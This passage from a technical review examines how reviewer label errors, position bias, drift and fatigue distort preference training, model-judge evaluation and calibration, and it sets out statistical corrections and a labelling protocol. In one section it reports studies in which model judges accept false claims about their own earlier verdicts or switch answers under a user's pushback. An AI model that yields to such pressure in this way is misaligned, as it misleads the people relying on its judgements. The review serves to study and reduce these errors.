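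FA-DPO can learn that reviewers often mislabel pairs of long answers, but it can't represent a tendency to choose the longer one by mistake. Its features are the same whichever answer won, so it assigns the same flip rate whether the reviewer chose the longer answer or the shorter one. For the same reason, it can't represent a shared bias towards comforting answers, or towards a model that always appeared on the left.

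RGPO can represent one person's habit of choosing B, because that person will differ from the others. If nearly everyone has the habit, the extra votes for B count as evidence that B is better, and a reviewer without the habit looks unreliable. RGPO also treats reviewers' errors as independent, which they aren't if everyone saw the answers in the same order. In MultiPref, a simple vote favoured the answers in one slot by 59.5% to 28.2%. Stronger models may have filled that slot, or reviewers may have leaned towards it, and RGPO cannot distinguish between these explanations.

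A training method that makes the wrong assumption about label errors can do worse than one that makes none. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) describes training a small model on HH-RLHF after flipping labels to favour shorter answers. With at least 20% of labels flipped, Dr. DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, did worse than plain DPO. The performance of the paper's own method, which gives less weight to pairs whose labels look fragile, declined more gradually as more labels were flipped.

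A developer can't identify a bias that all reviewers share from the text and the votes alone, because a better answer would produce the same votes. The developer also needs other data, such as votes on the same pair shown in both orders, or a record of which side each answer appeared on so that training can include the position term b.

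## How label errors distort evaluation and calibration

Random label errors mostly make a reward model less precise. In an evaluation, they also bias the result, and collecting more labels doesn't remove that bias.

### The ceiling on agreement

Suppose a model judge marks outputs as acceptable or unacceptable and is right 95% of the time. A developer checks it against reviewers who mislabel 10% of outputs, independently of the judge's errors. Judge and reviewer agree when both are right (0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%), so the developer measures 86% agreement. A perfect judge would agree with these reviewers only 90% of the time.

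Label errors also shrink measured differences in accuracy, as random flips in training data do. If the judge improves from 95% to 99% accuracy, it makes a fifth as many mistakes, but its agreement with the labels rises only from 86% to 89%.

If two reviewers each give the correct yes/no label to 90% of outputs and err independently, they will agree with each other on just 82%, less often than either agrees with a more accurate judge. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI models, compared a model judge with six reviewers on 90 answers. The judge agreed with the reviewers 86.7% of the time, and the reviewers agreed with one another about as often. If the judge and reviewers all erred independently and equally often, each would be right about 93% of the time.

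Developers can inspect the disagreements between a human reviewer and an automatic judge to find out who was wrong. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this for 3,212 outputs. Human and automatic labels matched 97.5% of the time, and the paper attributed 19% of the mismatches to people misreading. But this check misses every output that both the judge and the reviewer got wrong.

### Shared mistakes raise agreement

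With two possible verdicts, agreement depends on how often the judge and the reviewers are wrong about the same output:

agreement = 1 − judge's error rate − reviewers' error rate + 2 × share of outputs both get wrong

The table keeps the reviewers' error rate at 10%.

| Judge | Accuracy | Outputs both get wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 95% | 0.5% | 86% |
| Shares most of the reviewers' errors | 85% | 8% | 91% |
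| Makes exactly the reviewers' errors | 90% | 10% | 100% |

The judge in the second row makes three times as many mistakes as the one in the first, but a developer who chose by agreement with the reviewers would prefer it. A judge could share the reviewers' errors because it was trained on their labels, because it follows the same flawed instructions, or because it sees the answers in the same order and has the same order bias. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), for example, gave its judge and its two experts the same codebook. On one difficult distinction, kappa was 0.52 between judge and expert and 0.54 between the two experts. The similar figures suggest that the judge was about as reliable as a second expert, but only if the codebook didn't mislead all three.

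Checks for random error don't reveal whether two panels of reviewers are measuring different things. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one model judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Both panels' average scores were reliable, so correcting for noise would have given no reason to reject either panel as the standard. The experts' scores predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge's did, which suggests that the two panels were measuring different things.

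Testing a model judge only on items where reviewers are unanimous can still give a misleading measure of its accuracy. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five reviewers labelled each item, and a model judge matched their most common label more often when more of them agreed. Unanimous labels contain fewer random errors, but those items are probably also easier, and all five reviewers can share a bias. The reviewers were unanimous on only about a quarter of the items, so this test would also leave out most of the data.

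### Why a calibrated model looks overconfident

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Of the outputs it gives with 95% confidence, 95% should be correct. Developers check this by grouping outputs by confidence and counting how many in each group reviewers mark as correct. If reviewers mislabel 10% of correct outputs and 10% of incorrect ones, they will mark only 86% of the outputs in a good model's 95% group as correct. A perfectly calibrated model will then look nine points overconfident in that group.

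Real overconfidence can be about as large as the apparent overconfidence that label errors create. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 was 10.1 points overconfident on MMMU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with images. Those questions have known answers, so reviewers' mistakes can't explain the gap. On open-ended answers graded by people, a developer couldn't easily tell real overconfidence from the effect of reviewers' mistakes.

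A common remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling. For a right-or-wrong judgement, it divides the log-odds of every stated probability by the same number, T. Turning 95% into 86% takes a T of ln(0.95 / 0.05) / ln(0.86 / 0.14), or 1.62. The table applies this T to a model that was calibrated to begin with:

| Stated confidence, equal to true accuracy | Apparent accuracy with 10% label error | Confidence after scaling |
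|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 56% |
| 80% | 74% | 70% |
| 95% | 86% | 86% |
| 99% | 89% | 94% |

The scaled model is underconfident at every confidence level. If the developer sends outputs with less than 90% confidence to a person, that person will now spend time checking outputs that are right 95% of the time.

Lenient reviewers make a model look more accurate than it is. If they approve every good output and 30% of bad ones, a set of outputs that is 80% correct will appear 86% correct. Calibrating the model to these labels would make it overconfident, which is more dangerous than underconfidence if people use the model's confidence to decide what to check.

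*Attended Temperature Scaling* (2018) added random errors to the labels of image classifiers' validation data and reported that even a few per cent of wrong labels prevented temperature scaling from finding the best temperature. However, the lowest error rate tested was 10%, so the evidence for smaller rates is weak.

### Drift that looks like progress

Label errors can also make two equally good models score differently. Suppose that both give acceptable answers 80% of the time, and that reviewers wrongly reject 5% of good answers at any time of day. They judge the first model in the morning, when they wrongly approve 10% of bad answers, and the second in the afternoon, when they wrongly approve 30%. The first model's approval rate would then be 78%, and the second's 82%.

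- Morning: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 78% approved
- Afternoon: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 82% approved

The second model appears to be four points better. With about 770 answers from each model, this gap would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. With 2,000 from each, the 95% interval would run from about 1.5 to 6.5 points, so a larger evaluation makes the developer more confident in a false result.

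Drift can also hide a decline. The second model would still match the first model's 78% if only 74% of its answers were acceptable.

The morning approval rate is close to the true 80% only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. Reviewers wrongly reject 4% of all answers and wrongly approve 2%. A developer who compared the morning rate with a trusted figure would have been reassured and had no warning about the afternoon.

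### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often reviewers make each kind of mistake, simple algebra recovers the true share of good outputs. Let r be the share of outputs that reviewers approve, s the share of good outputs they approve, and α the share of bad outputs they approve. Then:

true share of good outputs = (r − α) / (s − α)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, it gives (0.78 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) for the morning and (0.82 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) for the afternoon. Both equal 80%, so the false improvement disappears.

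The correction fails if the developer measures error rates only in the morning and uses them for both models. The second model's corrected score is then (0.82 − 0.10) / 0.85, or about 85%, and the false gap grows from 4 points to nearly 5. Dividing by s − α magnifies any mismatch in the error rates, especially when reviewers are poor at telling good outputs from bad.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the same failure with model judges. When Mistral Large judged two models' answers to biology questions, its s − α was 0.38 for one model but only 0.09 for the other, little better than guessing. Fiedler found that using one set of error rates for two models could make the better one look worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. In a simulation, when the error rates differed enough, the shared correction was less accurate than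 no correction.

To estimate s and α, a developer needs a trusted subset of outputs whose correct labels are known by other means. Choi and colleagues suggest adjudication, in which experts or repeated reviews settle each case. The size of this subset limits the precision of the final estimate. If reviewers err 10% of the time in both directions and 80% of outputs are good, a subset of 100 good and 100 bad outputs leaves an uncertainty of about ±6 points, however many ordinary labels the developer collects. This estimate would be too imprecise to detect the four-point gap in the example.

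Developers can also use the same error rates to repair calibration. With 10% errors in both directions, a developer can count each approval as 1.125 and each rejection as −0.125, which average out to the correct labels. A group with 86% approvals then averages 0.95, the correct value. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) develops this idea for items with several labels each, but doesn't guarantee that every adjustment fitted this way will improve calibration. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) instead corrects the apparent accuracy of each confidence group and then chooses the T that best fits the corrected figures.

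### When the yardstick for a judge is also wrong

Most recent work uses the correction on model judges, with human labels as the trusted subset. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, illustrate why judges need it. A judge that approves 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones gives a score of 60% to a model that is right 50% of the time, and 84% to one that is right 90% of the time. It therefore overstates the accuracy of weak models and understates that of strong ones. Lee and colleagues correct for this and calculate a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. They state in a footnote that they treat human evaluation as the ground truth.

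Choi and colleagues work out what happens without that assumption. A developer who compares the judge with fallible reviewers measures how often the judge agrees with them, not how often it is right. Suppose 80% of outputs are good, the judge approves 95% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones, and reviewers approve 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones. Nearly a third of the outputs that reviewers reject are good, and the judge approves most of those. Measured against the reviewers' labels, the judge therefore appears to approve 33% of bad outputs, over six times the true rate.

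With these apparent rates, the correction estimates that 74% of outputs are good, which is the share the reviewers approve, errors included. A second correction, using the reviewers' own error rates, raises the estimate to the true 80%.

Reusing the judge's apparent rates for a different model can cause a much larger error. If only half of that model's outputs are good, the judge approves 50% of all its outputs, which happens to be the correct figure. Applying the correction from the first model changes this to 29%. The true error rates of the judge and the reviewers haven't changed, but the judge's apparent rates were specific to a model with 80% good outputs.

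Choi and colleagues' double correction also assumes that the judge and reviewers err independently of each other on good outputs, and likewise on bad ones. This assumption fails if the judge and reviewers share a bias, or if some outputs are hard for both. Choi and colleagues add that if the reviewers' error rates are unknown, one label per output isn't generally enough to determine a model's true accuracy.

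Developers face other difficulties in practice:

- *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrected a model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs drawn from different peer reviews. The researchers had measured its error rates on a set without any pairs of two human reviews, and had to assume that the same rates applied to those.
- In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge reported no defects in the conversations of an AI agent that handled transactions, although people had confirmed 23. The formula can't recover defects from a reported rate of zero, and returned zero or less.

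Using a model as a judge may not save human work. Choi and colleagues paired eight models as judges and test subjects on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Only 6 of the 56 pairings would need fewer human labels to estimate the judge's error rates than to check the answers directly. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would still have required four times as many human labels as checking directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that approved every answer would have been almost as accurate. These comparisons assume that the human labels contain no errors.

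### Do model judges escape these errors?

Model judges don't get tired, but they can have position bias. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models by giving them pairs of answers in both orders. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the same answer in both orders 82% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku did so 57% of the time, and only 23% of the time on a set of software development tasks. Randomness explains little of this inconsistency, since GPT-4 gave its most common verdict 97% of the time when it judged the same pair in the same order three times.

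Swapping the order of the answers changed GPT-4's choice of winner in nearly a fifth of MT-Bench pairs. These reversals favoured the first answer about as often as the second, so a single position term b would be close to zero. The direction of the bias also depended on the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no overall preference for either position on MT-Bench but favoured the second answer on the software tasks.

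Shi and colleagues conclude that answer position affects judgments most when the answers are close in quality. This is plausible, but their method partly produces the result. They measured the difference in quality by how often the judge preferred each model, and counted a tie whenever swapping the answers reversed the judge's preference. Frequent reversals therefore automatically made two models look closer in quality. All 15 AI judges date from 2024 or earlier.

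More recent models that judge images can have a much larger bias. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, used 729 pairs of images for which people had already chosen the one that better matched a caption. They asked five open-weight models to choose, with the images in each order:

| Judge | Picks people's choice when it is first | Picks it when it is second | Gap (points) | Correct in one random order | Correct with both orders combined |
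|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | 86.4% | 43.3% | 43 | 64.8% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.6% | 45.1% | 42 | 65.8% | 70.1% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 83.2% | 49.7% | 34 | 66.4% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 78.6% | 57.2% | 21 | 67.9% | 70.2% |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 68.4% | 61.0% | 7 | 64.7% | 64.5% |

People paid to compare chatbot answers have shown a position bias of at most a few points, though they were judging text rather than images. Combining a judge's confidence from both image orders cancels a constant preference for the first image, and it made four of the five judges more accurate. A small position bias doesn't guarantee accuracy, since UnifiedReward-7B had the smallest bias but was the least accurate after this correction.

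The bias also affected training. Chang and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B to reward an image generator. In one setup, the model compared each pair of images only once, with the one generated earlier shown first. Because of this order, the average reward fell from 0.625 for the first image in a group of eight to 0.376 for the last.

Language-model judges that score one output at a time can favour certain positions in the list of scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated the five options in a scoring guide so that each score appeared equally often in each position, which meant an unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first and GPT-OSS-120B was nearly even. Across the judges and datasets tested, changing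 the order of the guide changed the top-scoring answer for 15% to 41% of prompts. Averaging over several orders reduced the bias, but clearly improved agreement with people mainly for the most biased judges.

Wu tested whether model judges would accept a choice they hadn't made, as people did in the swapped-answer experiment. Fifteen models compared 200 pairs of answers and explained their choices. Wu then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. People accepted far more of the swaps, but the models still had both answers and their own earlier explanation in their context.

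Some models did much worse when Wu had them give only their choice at first, without that explanation. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false claim rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Acceptance also rose significantly in three other models, while six still rejected the claim almost every time. Open disagreement had a much stronger effect than a false claim. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but called the other answer much better and suggested reconsidering, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. A judge that grades each pair once and receives no reply isn't exposed to this pressure, but one that discusses its verdicts with a user or another model might be.

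Wu also reports that models accepted the false claim more often when their original preference was weak. However, Wu classed a preference as weak if the model had picked the answer that the dataset's human reviewers rejected. A model that accepted the claim in those cases ended up with the answer the reviewers had chosen, so its inconsistency would have raised its measured agreement with people.

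## How to detect and reduce these errors

Model judges have their own order effects, so developers have to deal with such effects whether they use human reviewers or models. The easiest method is to arrange the work so that any error falls equally on everything the developer wants to compare, because the size of the error then hardly matters.

### Arranging the work so that errors cancel

On a comparison screen, software can choose at random which output goes on the left. Over 100 comparisons, a model will usually be on the left between 40 and 60 times. This imbalance is harmless if reviewers' bias toward the left is small. If they choose the left one of two equally good outputs 52.5% of the time, a model that is on the left 60 times in 100 wins 50.5% of its comparisons instead of 50%. Counterbalancing removes the remaining effect by putting each model on the left exactly half the time.

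On an approve-or-reject screen, a developer can put "Approve" on the left for half of the reviewers and on the right for the other half. Moving the buttons from item to item would probably cause misclicks. Asking for a short reason after every verdict, not only after rejections, makes approving as tiring as rejecting.

Each reviewer also needs a separate random order of items. King, who leads instructional design projects at the Wharton School, reports that the grading software Canvas has added a setting that shuffles students to address the surname effect described earlier. Someone is still graded last, but not the same student every time. Shuffling alone can put very similar items next to each other, so *LLMAdBench* did not allow the same advertised product in consecutive questions.

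Reviewers agree less when each sees the items in a different order. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), people scored how subjective texts were, each in a different random order. One noticed giving a text a lower score after several highly subjective texts in a row than it might have received after more objective ones. Because the orders differed, this effect probably added to their disagreement. A shared order would have hidden the effect without removing it. Agreement is therefore likely to fall a little when a developer switches to separate orders, but that drop isn't a sign of worse labels.

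Mixing models and versions within every session protects comparisons from drift. If every session in the earlier example had contained equal numbers of outputs from both models, the two equally good models would both have scored about 80%, instead of 78% and 82%. Mixing also keeps the share of bad outputs steady, which matters because people's standards can shift when bad outputs become rare. Zamaraeva and colleagues kept some sentences from 2019 papers in their second batch for this reason, although they mainly wanted to study sentences from 2026.

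Mixing the models' answers in one review queue protects the comparison between models better than it protects each model's own score. If reviewers are too lenient all day, both models score too high. The comparison is also biased when a reviewing error affects one model more than the other. Tired reviewers who skip the ends of long answers will miss more of the wordier model's mistakes, however well the developer shuffles the queue.

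### Hidden repeats with the sides swapped

To measure these errors, a developer can show a reviewer the same pair of outputs again, without notice and with the sides swapped. A reviewer who must choose one output each time will pick the same output twice, the left side twice or the right side twice. If left-left results outnumber right-right results, or the reverse, this indicates position bias.

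McNemar's test checks whether a surplus of choices for one side is larger than chance would produce. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it for language models that label data, and it works equally well for people. Suppose a team of reviewers sees 100 pairs of outputs twice, with the sides swapped the second time. They pick the same output both times in 70 cases, the left side twice in 20 and the right side twice in 10. The test statistic is (20 − 10)² / (20 + 10), or 3.3, just below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. These reviewers chose the left side 55% of the time. That is a larger lean than most studies of paid reviewers have found, yet 100 repeats were too few to establish it.

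The repeat should come in a later session than the original, since repeats within one batch can miss a jump between batches, as they did in the "rather than" study.

How the developer chooses the repeats also matters. In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) warn about the common practice in educational testing of choosing old answers for rescoring based on their original scores. A test organisation might take equal numbers of answers from each score so that rare scores are well represented. If it then compares the old and new averages in the usual way, it can find drift where there is none.

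An invented example shows how. Suppose 80% of outputs are good and reviewers mislabel 10% of outputs in both directions, in March and April alike. They approve 74% of outputs in each month. In April, the developer repeats 100 outputs that they approved in March and 100 that they rejected:

| March verdict | Outputs repeated | Approved again in April |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 100 | 88 |
| Rejected | 100 | 35 |
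| Total | 200 | 123 |

The approval rate for these 200 outputs seems to rise from 50% to about 61%, although nobody's standard has changed. Nearly a third of the rejections were mistakes, and most of those outputs get the right label the second time. Few of the approved outputs were bad, so there are fewer mistaken approvals to correct.

Choosing repeats at random avoids the problem. A developer who needs extra repeats of rare verdicts can compare them with second labels from an earlier month on outputs with the same first verdict. For example, if second reviewers approved 35% of rejected outputs in March, the same rate in April is no evidence of drift. In simulations by Donoghue and Sgammato, only this kind of comparison was effective.

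Hidden repeats seem uncommon. Ghafouri and colleagues studied self-contradiction in two less popular datasets because the widely used ones lacked repeated items, reworded versions or information on timing. They accept that repeating every item would cost too much and suggest repeating a small subset, but they leave open how small it can be.

### Control items and logs

Giving reviewers the same item twice measures their consistency, but a reviewer can be consistently wrong. Control items, which have known answers, measure accuracy. In airport security, for example, software routinely adds simulated weapons to the X-ray images of real bags.

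Many projects use very easy control items. For *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether model judges favour their own outputs, researchers wrote answers that plainly deserved low ratings. They removed anyone who repeatedly failed to notice and had other people redo their work. Average accuracy on these items was over 97%. These items identify people who aren't reading, but a reviewer can become much less accurate on ordinary outputs and still pass. Nine of the photo sorters whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points had passed their dataset's attention checks.

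*LLMAdBench* checked whether participants had looked at the outputs, without needing an expert. It asked them which of two answers placed an advert earlier and had them submit the advert's text, which software compared with the original. Passing this check shows that a participant looked at the outputs, but not that they judged them well.

Harder control items need agreed labels. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) describes how a testing company did this. Its 1,329 scorers gave marks from 0 to 2 to short written answers by American school pupils. Answers that experts had already scored made up 5% of the work, and the scorers couldn't tell which they were. Two people independently scored another 15%. The expert-scored answers produced 644,670 checks, or about 485 per scorer.

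On average, scorers were about 0.16 points away from the experts' score, and this didn't change noticeably over the weeks of the project, though individual scorers varied from day to day. Evening scorers were 0.012 points further from the experts than daytime scorers. This tiny difference may not be due to the hour, since people chose their own shifts. The stable average is good evidence that drift isn't inevitable. But these scorers had passed a qualifying test, and supervisors used the hidden answers to correct them as they worked, so the result may not hold for a project without such checks.

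Differences between pupils' answers explained 22% of the variation in accuracy, while differences between scorers explained only 3%. Some answers were much harder to score than others, so a developer who happens to place the harder control items late in a session will see a decline in accuracy that looks like fatigue. Drawing control items at random for each reviewer and each part of the session prevents this.

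Pairs of identical outputs are another kind of control item. Qiu and colleagues used them to check that people rating similarity noticed when two answers were the same. On a screen that forces a choice, identical pairs would measure position bias directly, because the options differ only in position. But reviewers would soon notice them, and might respond differently than they do to ordinary close pairs.

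These methods are of little use unless the software records the right data. For every label, it should log the reviewer, which side of the screen each output was on, the item's place in the queue, when the item appeared and when the reviewer answered, and the versions of the model, screen and guidelines. The developer can also use the record of sides, which the training methods for flipped labels don't use, to fit a model such as factorBT.

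Patterns in a log are better for deciding whose work to check than whose labels to discard. In the Setswana project, Abdulmumin and colleagues found that runs of five or more identical labels became more common from the fifth batch onwards, mainly for two of the three students. Agreement also fell most steeply in those batches. But long runs are only a weak sign of carelessness, so it would have been sensible to give those two students more control items.

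### How many labels it takes

Small biases take many labels to detect. Researchers usually plan for 80% power at the 5% level, meaning that they want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. To distinguish a left share of p from an even split, they need:

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

For p = 0.525, this is (1.40 / 0.025)², or about 3,100 comparisons. With the 1,500 comparisons mentioned earlier for a single reviewer, a bias of this size would be right at the threshold of significance, so it would go undetected about half the time.

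To detect a fall in accuracy from p₁ to p₂ between two periods, the number of control items in each period is:

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here m is the average of p₁ and p₂. For a fall from 80% to 70%, the result is (1.20 + 0.51)² / 0.1², or about 290 in each period.

| Effect | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Left share of 60% | 190 |
| Left share of 55% | 780 |
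| Left share of 52.5% | 3,100 |
| Accuracy falls from 80% to 60% | 80 in each period |
| Accuracy falls from 80% to 70% | 290 in each period |
| Accuracy falls from 80% to 75% | 1,090 in each period |

If 5% of the queue is control items, reviewers must label 5,800 items in each period to cover 290 controls. A large vendor can reach that number across its whole workforce, but a single reviewer's 10-point decline will usually go unnoticed.

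These figures hold only if every label is independent. Reviewers have personal habits, so 100 labels from one person give less information about the group than one label from each of 100 people. If the share of left-hand choices varies between reviewers with a standard deviation of five percentage points, and each person labels 100 pairs, the number of comparisons needed rises from 3,100 to about 6,200.

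### What extra reviewers buy

Developers often respond to unreliable labels by asking three people and taking the majority verdict. If each person is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong when two or all three are wrong, which happens 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of the time. This roughly halves the error rate but triples the cost of labeling.

Majority voting amplifies a bias that reviewers share. If two outputs are equally good and each reviewer has a 55% chance of choosing the one on the left, that output wins a three-reviewer vote 57.5% of the time.

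| Reviewers per item | Wrong majority, independent errors of 20% | Majority for the left, shared lean of 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 57.5% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 59.3% |

The figures in the second column apply when all reviewers see the outputs in the same order. If one of the three reviewers sees the reverse order, the output on the left for the other two wins 52.5% of the time. If the number of reviewers is even and half see each order, neither output has an advantage.

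Collecting more votes per item isn't always the best use of money, even when errors are random. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two closely matched models wins more often across many prompts. If reviewers mislabel 20% of comparisons at random, the developer needs 2.8 times as many comparisons as with perfect labels. Taking the majority of three votes reduces this to 1.6 times, but each comparison then needs three labels, so the total is 4.8 times as many labels. Single labels on more prompts would be cheaper. Majority votes make more sense when each item's own label matters, as in a test set for checking automatic graders.

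### Session length and breaks

Limits on working time are a common precaution, but many are based on laboratory experiments like Mackworth's. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention guidance that people who screen cervical samples should take a break every 10 to 15 minutes, and European rules that limit continuous viewing of airport baggage to about 20 minutes. They found only four studies of whether performance declines in real monitoring work. In the airport study, screeners who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks detected as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes. But the study involved only 22 people, and performance did decline when bags came quickly.

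The best test of an intervention comes from breast screening in England, where two experts read every woman's mammograms. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) reasoned that if experts miss more cancers late in a batch, the second expert should read it in reverse, so that at least one of the two is fresh for each woman. Software randomly assigned 37,688 batches, with a median of 35 women each, to be read in the same order or in opposite orders.

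The experts detected cancer in 0.88% of women when the two of them read a batch in opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, which excludes the 0.05-point gain that the trial was designed to detect. Detection didn't fall during a batch, so there was no decline for reversal to correct. Recalls became rarer during a batch, but reversing the order changed neither the overall recall rate nor how often the experts disagreed. In most centres the second expert could see the first one's decision, but the result was the same in the 16 centres that hid it.

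A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so this trial is weak evidence about a full day's work. But the later analysis of longer sessions, described above, also found no significant fall in detection, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting experts choose when to stop.

Their data also show that breaks can change an expert's standard. After at least eight hours away from reading, experts began by recalling about 5% of women. When the researchers also counted sessions that followed breaks as short as 20 minutes, the starting rate was 4.7%. If labelling works the same way, a compulsory break at eleven o'clock would make every labeller's standard jump at the same time.

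Other evidence on radiologists points the opposite way. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop study of 197 radiologists in which 83% of healthy mammograms were read correctly in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. Experts may behave differently when no patient depends on their answer, as in a workshop or when labelling chatbot answers.

Scoring spoken English resembles labelling more than screening does, because scorers judge open-ended answers against written standards. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 scorers on four schedules. The scorers rated about 14,000 TOEFL recordings, 5,446 of which already had a "true" score, so the researchers could measure accuracy as well as consistency. Scorers with shorter shifts or shorter sessions were generally more productive, accurate and consistent. The most accurate and consistent group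 worked six-hour shifts split into three two-hour sessions.

This study supports limiting sessions to about two hours more strongly than it supports a break every 20 minutes. It can't identify the ideal session length, because it compared only four schedules and, if the groups were equal in size, each had only 18 people. Overall accuracy was high on every schedule. A developer could start with two-hour sessions and let reviewers take short breaks when they choose, then randomly assign some reviewers to shorter sessions and compare the groups' accuracy on control items.

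### Sending work to whoever is more reliable at the time

A developer can also accept that reviewers' reliability changes and assign work accordingly. In a method called learning to defer, a system sends an item to a human expert if the expert is more likely than the model to be right, and otherwise uses the model's answer. Standard versions assume that the expert's accuracy on a given item stays the same.

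In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou and colleagues let the expert's accuracy change over time. One version of their method learns a separate deferral rule for each position in a sequence. Another uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one item to the next, including whether the expert's last checked answer was correct. If the expert has started making mistakes, the system assigns more items to the model.

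They tested it on photographs with simulated experts who followed the accuracy curves of reviewers 454, 1004 and 54, the three real people described earlier. The table gives the share of photographs that the model and the expert together got right:

| Reviewer whose curve the expert followed | Standard method | Recurrent version | Recurrent version, never told whether the expert was right |
|---|---|---|---|
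| 454 (sharp late decline) | 90.4% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| 1004 (collapse and recovery) | 91.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| 54 (gradual changes) | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

The last column shows that the gain barely depended on feedback about the expert's answers, because the system had already learned in training when that expert's accuracy would decline. With a real reviewer, nobody knows this in advance. Feedback was more useful when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but it still added at most about 0.6 points.

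Mou and colleagues also replayed the three reviewers' real answers. The method gained 3.8 points for reviewer 454 and 1.8 for reviewer 1004, while the 0.8-point gain for reviewer 54 could be due to chance. The replay shows that the method can handle real mistakes. It doesn't show that the method can predict a reviewer's next session, because the researchers had built the accuracy curves from those same answers.

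The other two tests relied more on simulation. For chest X-rays, the researchers took a curve from a study of tired radiologists and exaggerated the drift to make differences between methods easier to see. The average AUROC, a measure of how well a system separates X-rays with a condition from those without it, rose from 0.79 to 0.84. For hate speech, they invented three curves, and the recurrent version gained 0.9 to 1.4 points.

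To use this system on chatbot answers, a developer would need correct labels for training and some way to check the reviewer's later answers. Many preference judgements have neither. The system also can't detect that a reviewer has recovered if it has stopped sending them work. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use the accuracy records to monitor staff. For now, a simpler option is to have other people relabel a block of items when a reviewer's accuracy on control items drops sharply.

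### A protocol for 1,000 comparisons

Suppose a developer wants to compare two models on 1,000 prompts and has ten reviewers who take about two minutes per comparison.

1. Two reviewers judge each pair, one with the first model on the left and the other with it on the right. Each reviewer judges 200 pairs and sees each model on the left 100 times.
2. Software shuffles the pairs separately for each reviewer and divides them into four sessions of 50 on different days, with both models and all topics in every session.
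3. Each session also contains five control items, drawn at random from a pool of 40 pairs whose answers experts have agreed on. They are of ordinary difficulty and spread evenly through the session.
4. Each reviewer sees 20 randomly chosen pairs again in a later session, with the sides swapped.
5. Software logs the side, queue position and times for every label. Before looking at the results, the developer decides which findings would lead to relabelling.
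6. When the two reviewers of a pair disagree, each model gets half a win.

Each session lasts about two hours. The reviewers take 80 hours to produce 2,400 labels, whereas labelling every pair once would take 33 hours. Experts spend additional time on the control items.

If reviewers disagree on 35% of pairs and neither model is far ahead, the developer can estimate the winning share to within about 2.5 percentage points. The design cancels position bias whether or not anyone detects it. It also has an 80% chance of detecting the bias if reviewers as a group choose the left output about 52.6% of the time, or slightly more often if their habits differ. A single reviewer would have to choose the left output about 60% of the time for the same chance of detection. The 200 repeats measure how often reviewers agree with their own earlier choices, to within about six percentage points.

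The protocol is much weaker at detecting fatigue. With 100 control items in the first halves of sessions and 100 in the second halves, it would reliably detect a fall in accuracy from 80% only if accuracy dropped to about 62% or lower. Detecting a fall to 70% would take nearly 600 control items, which would add about 13 more hours and require a larger pool.

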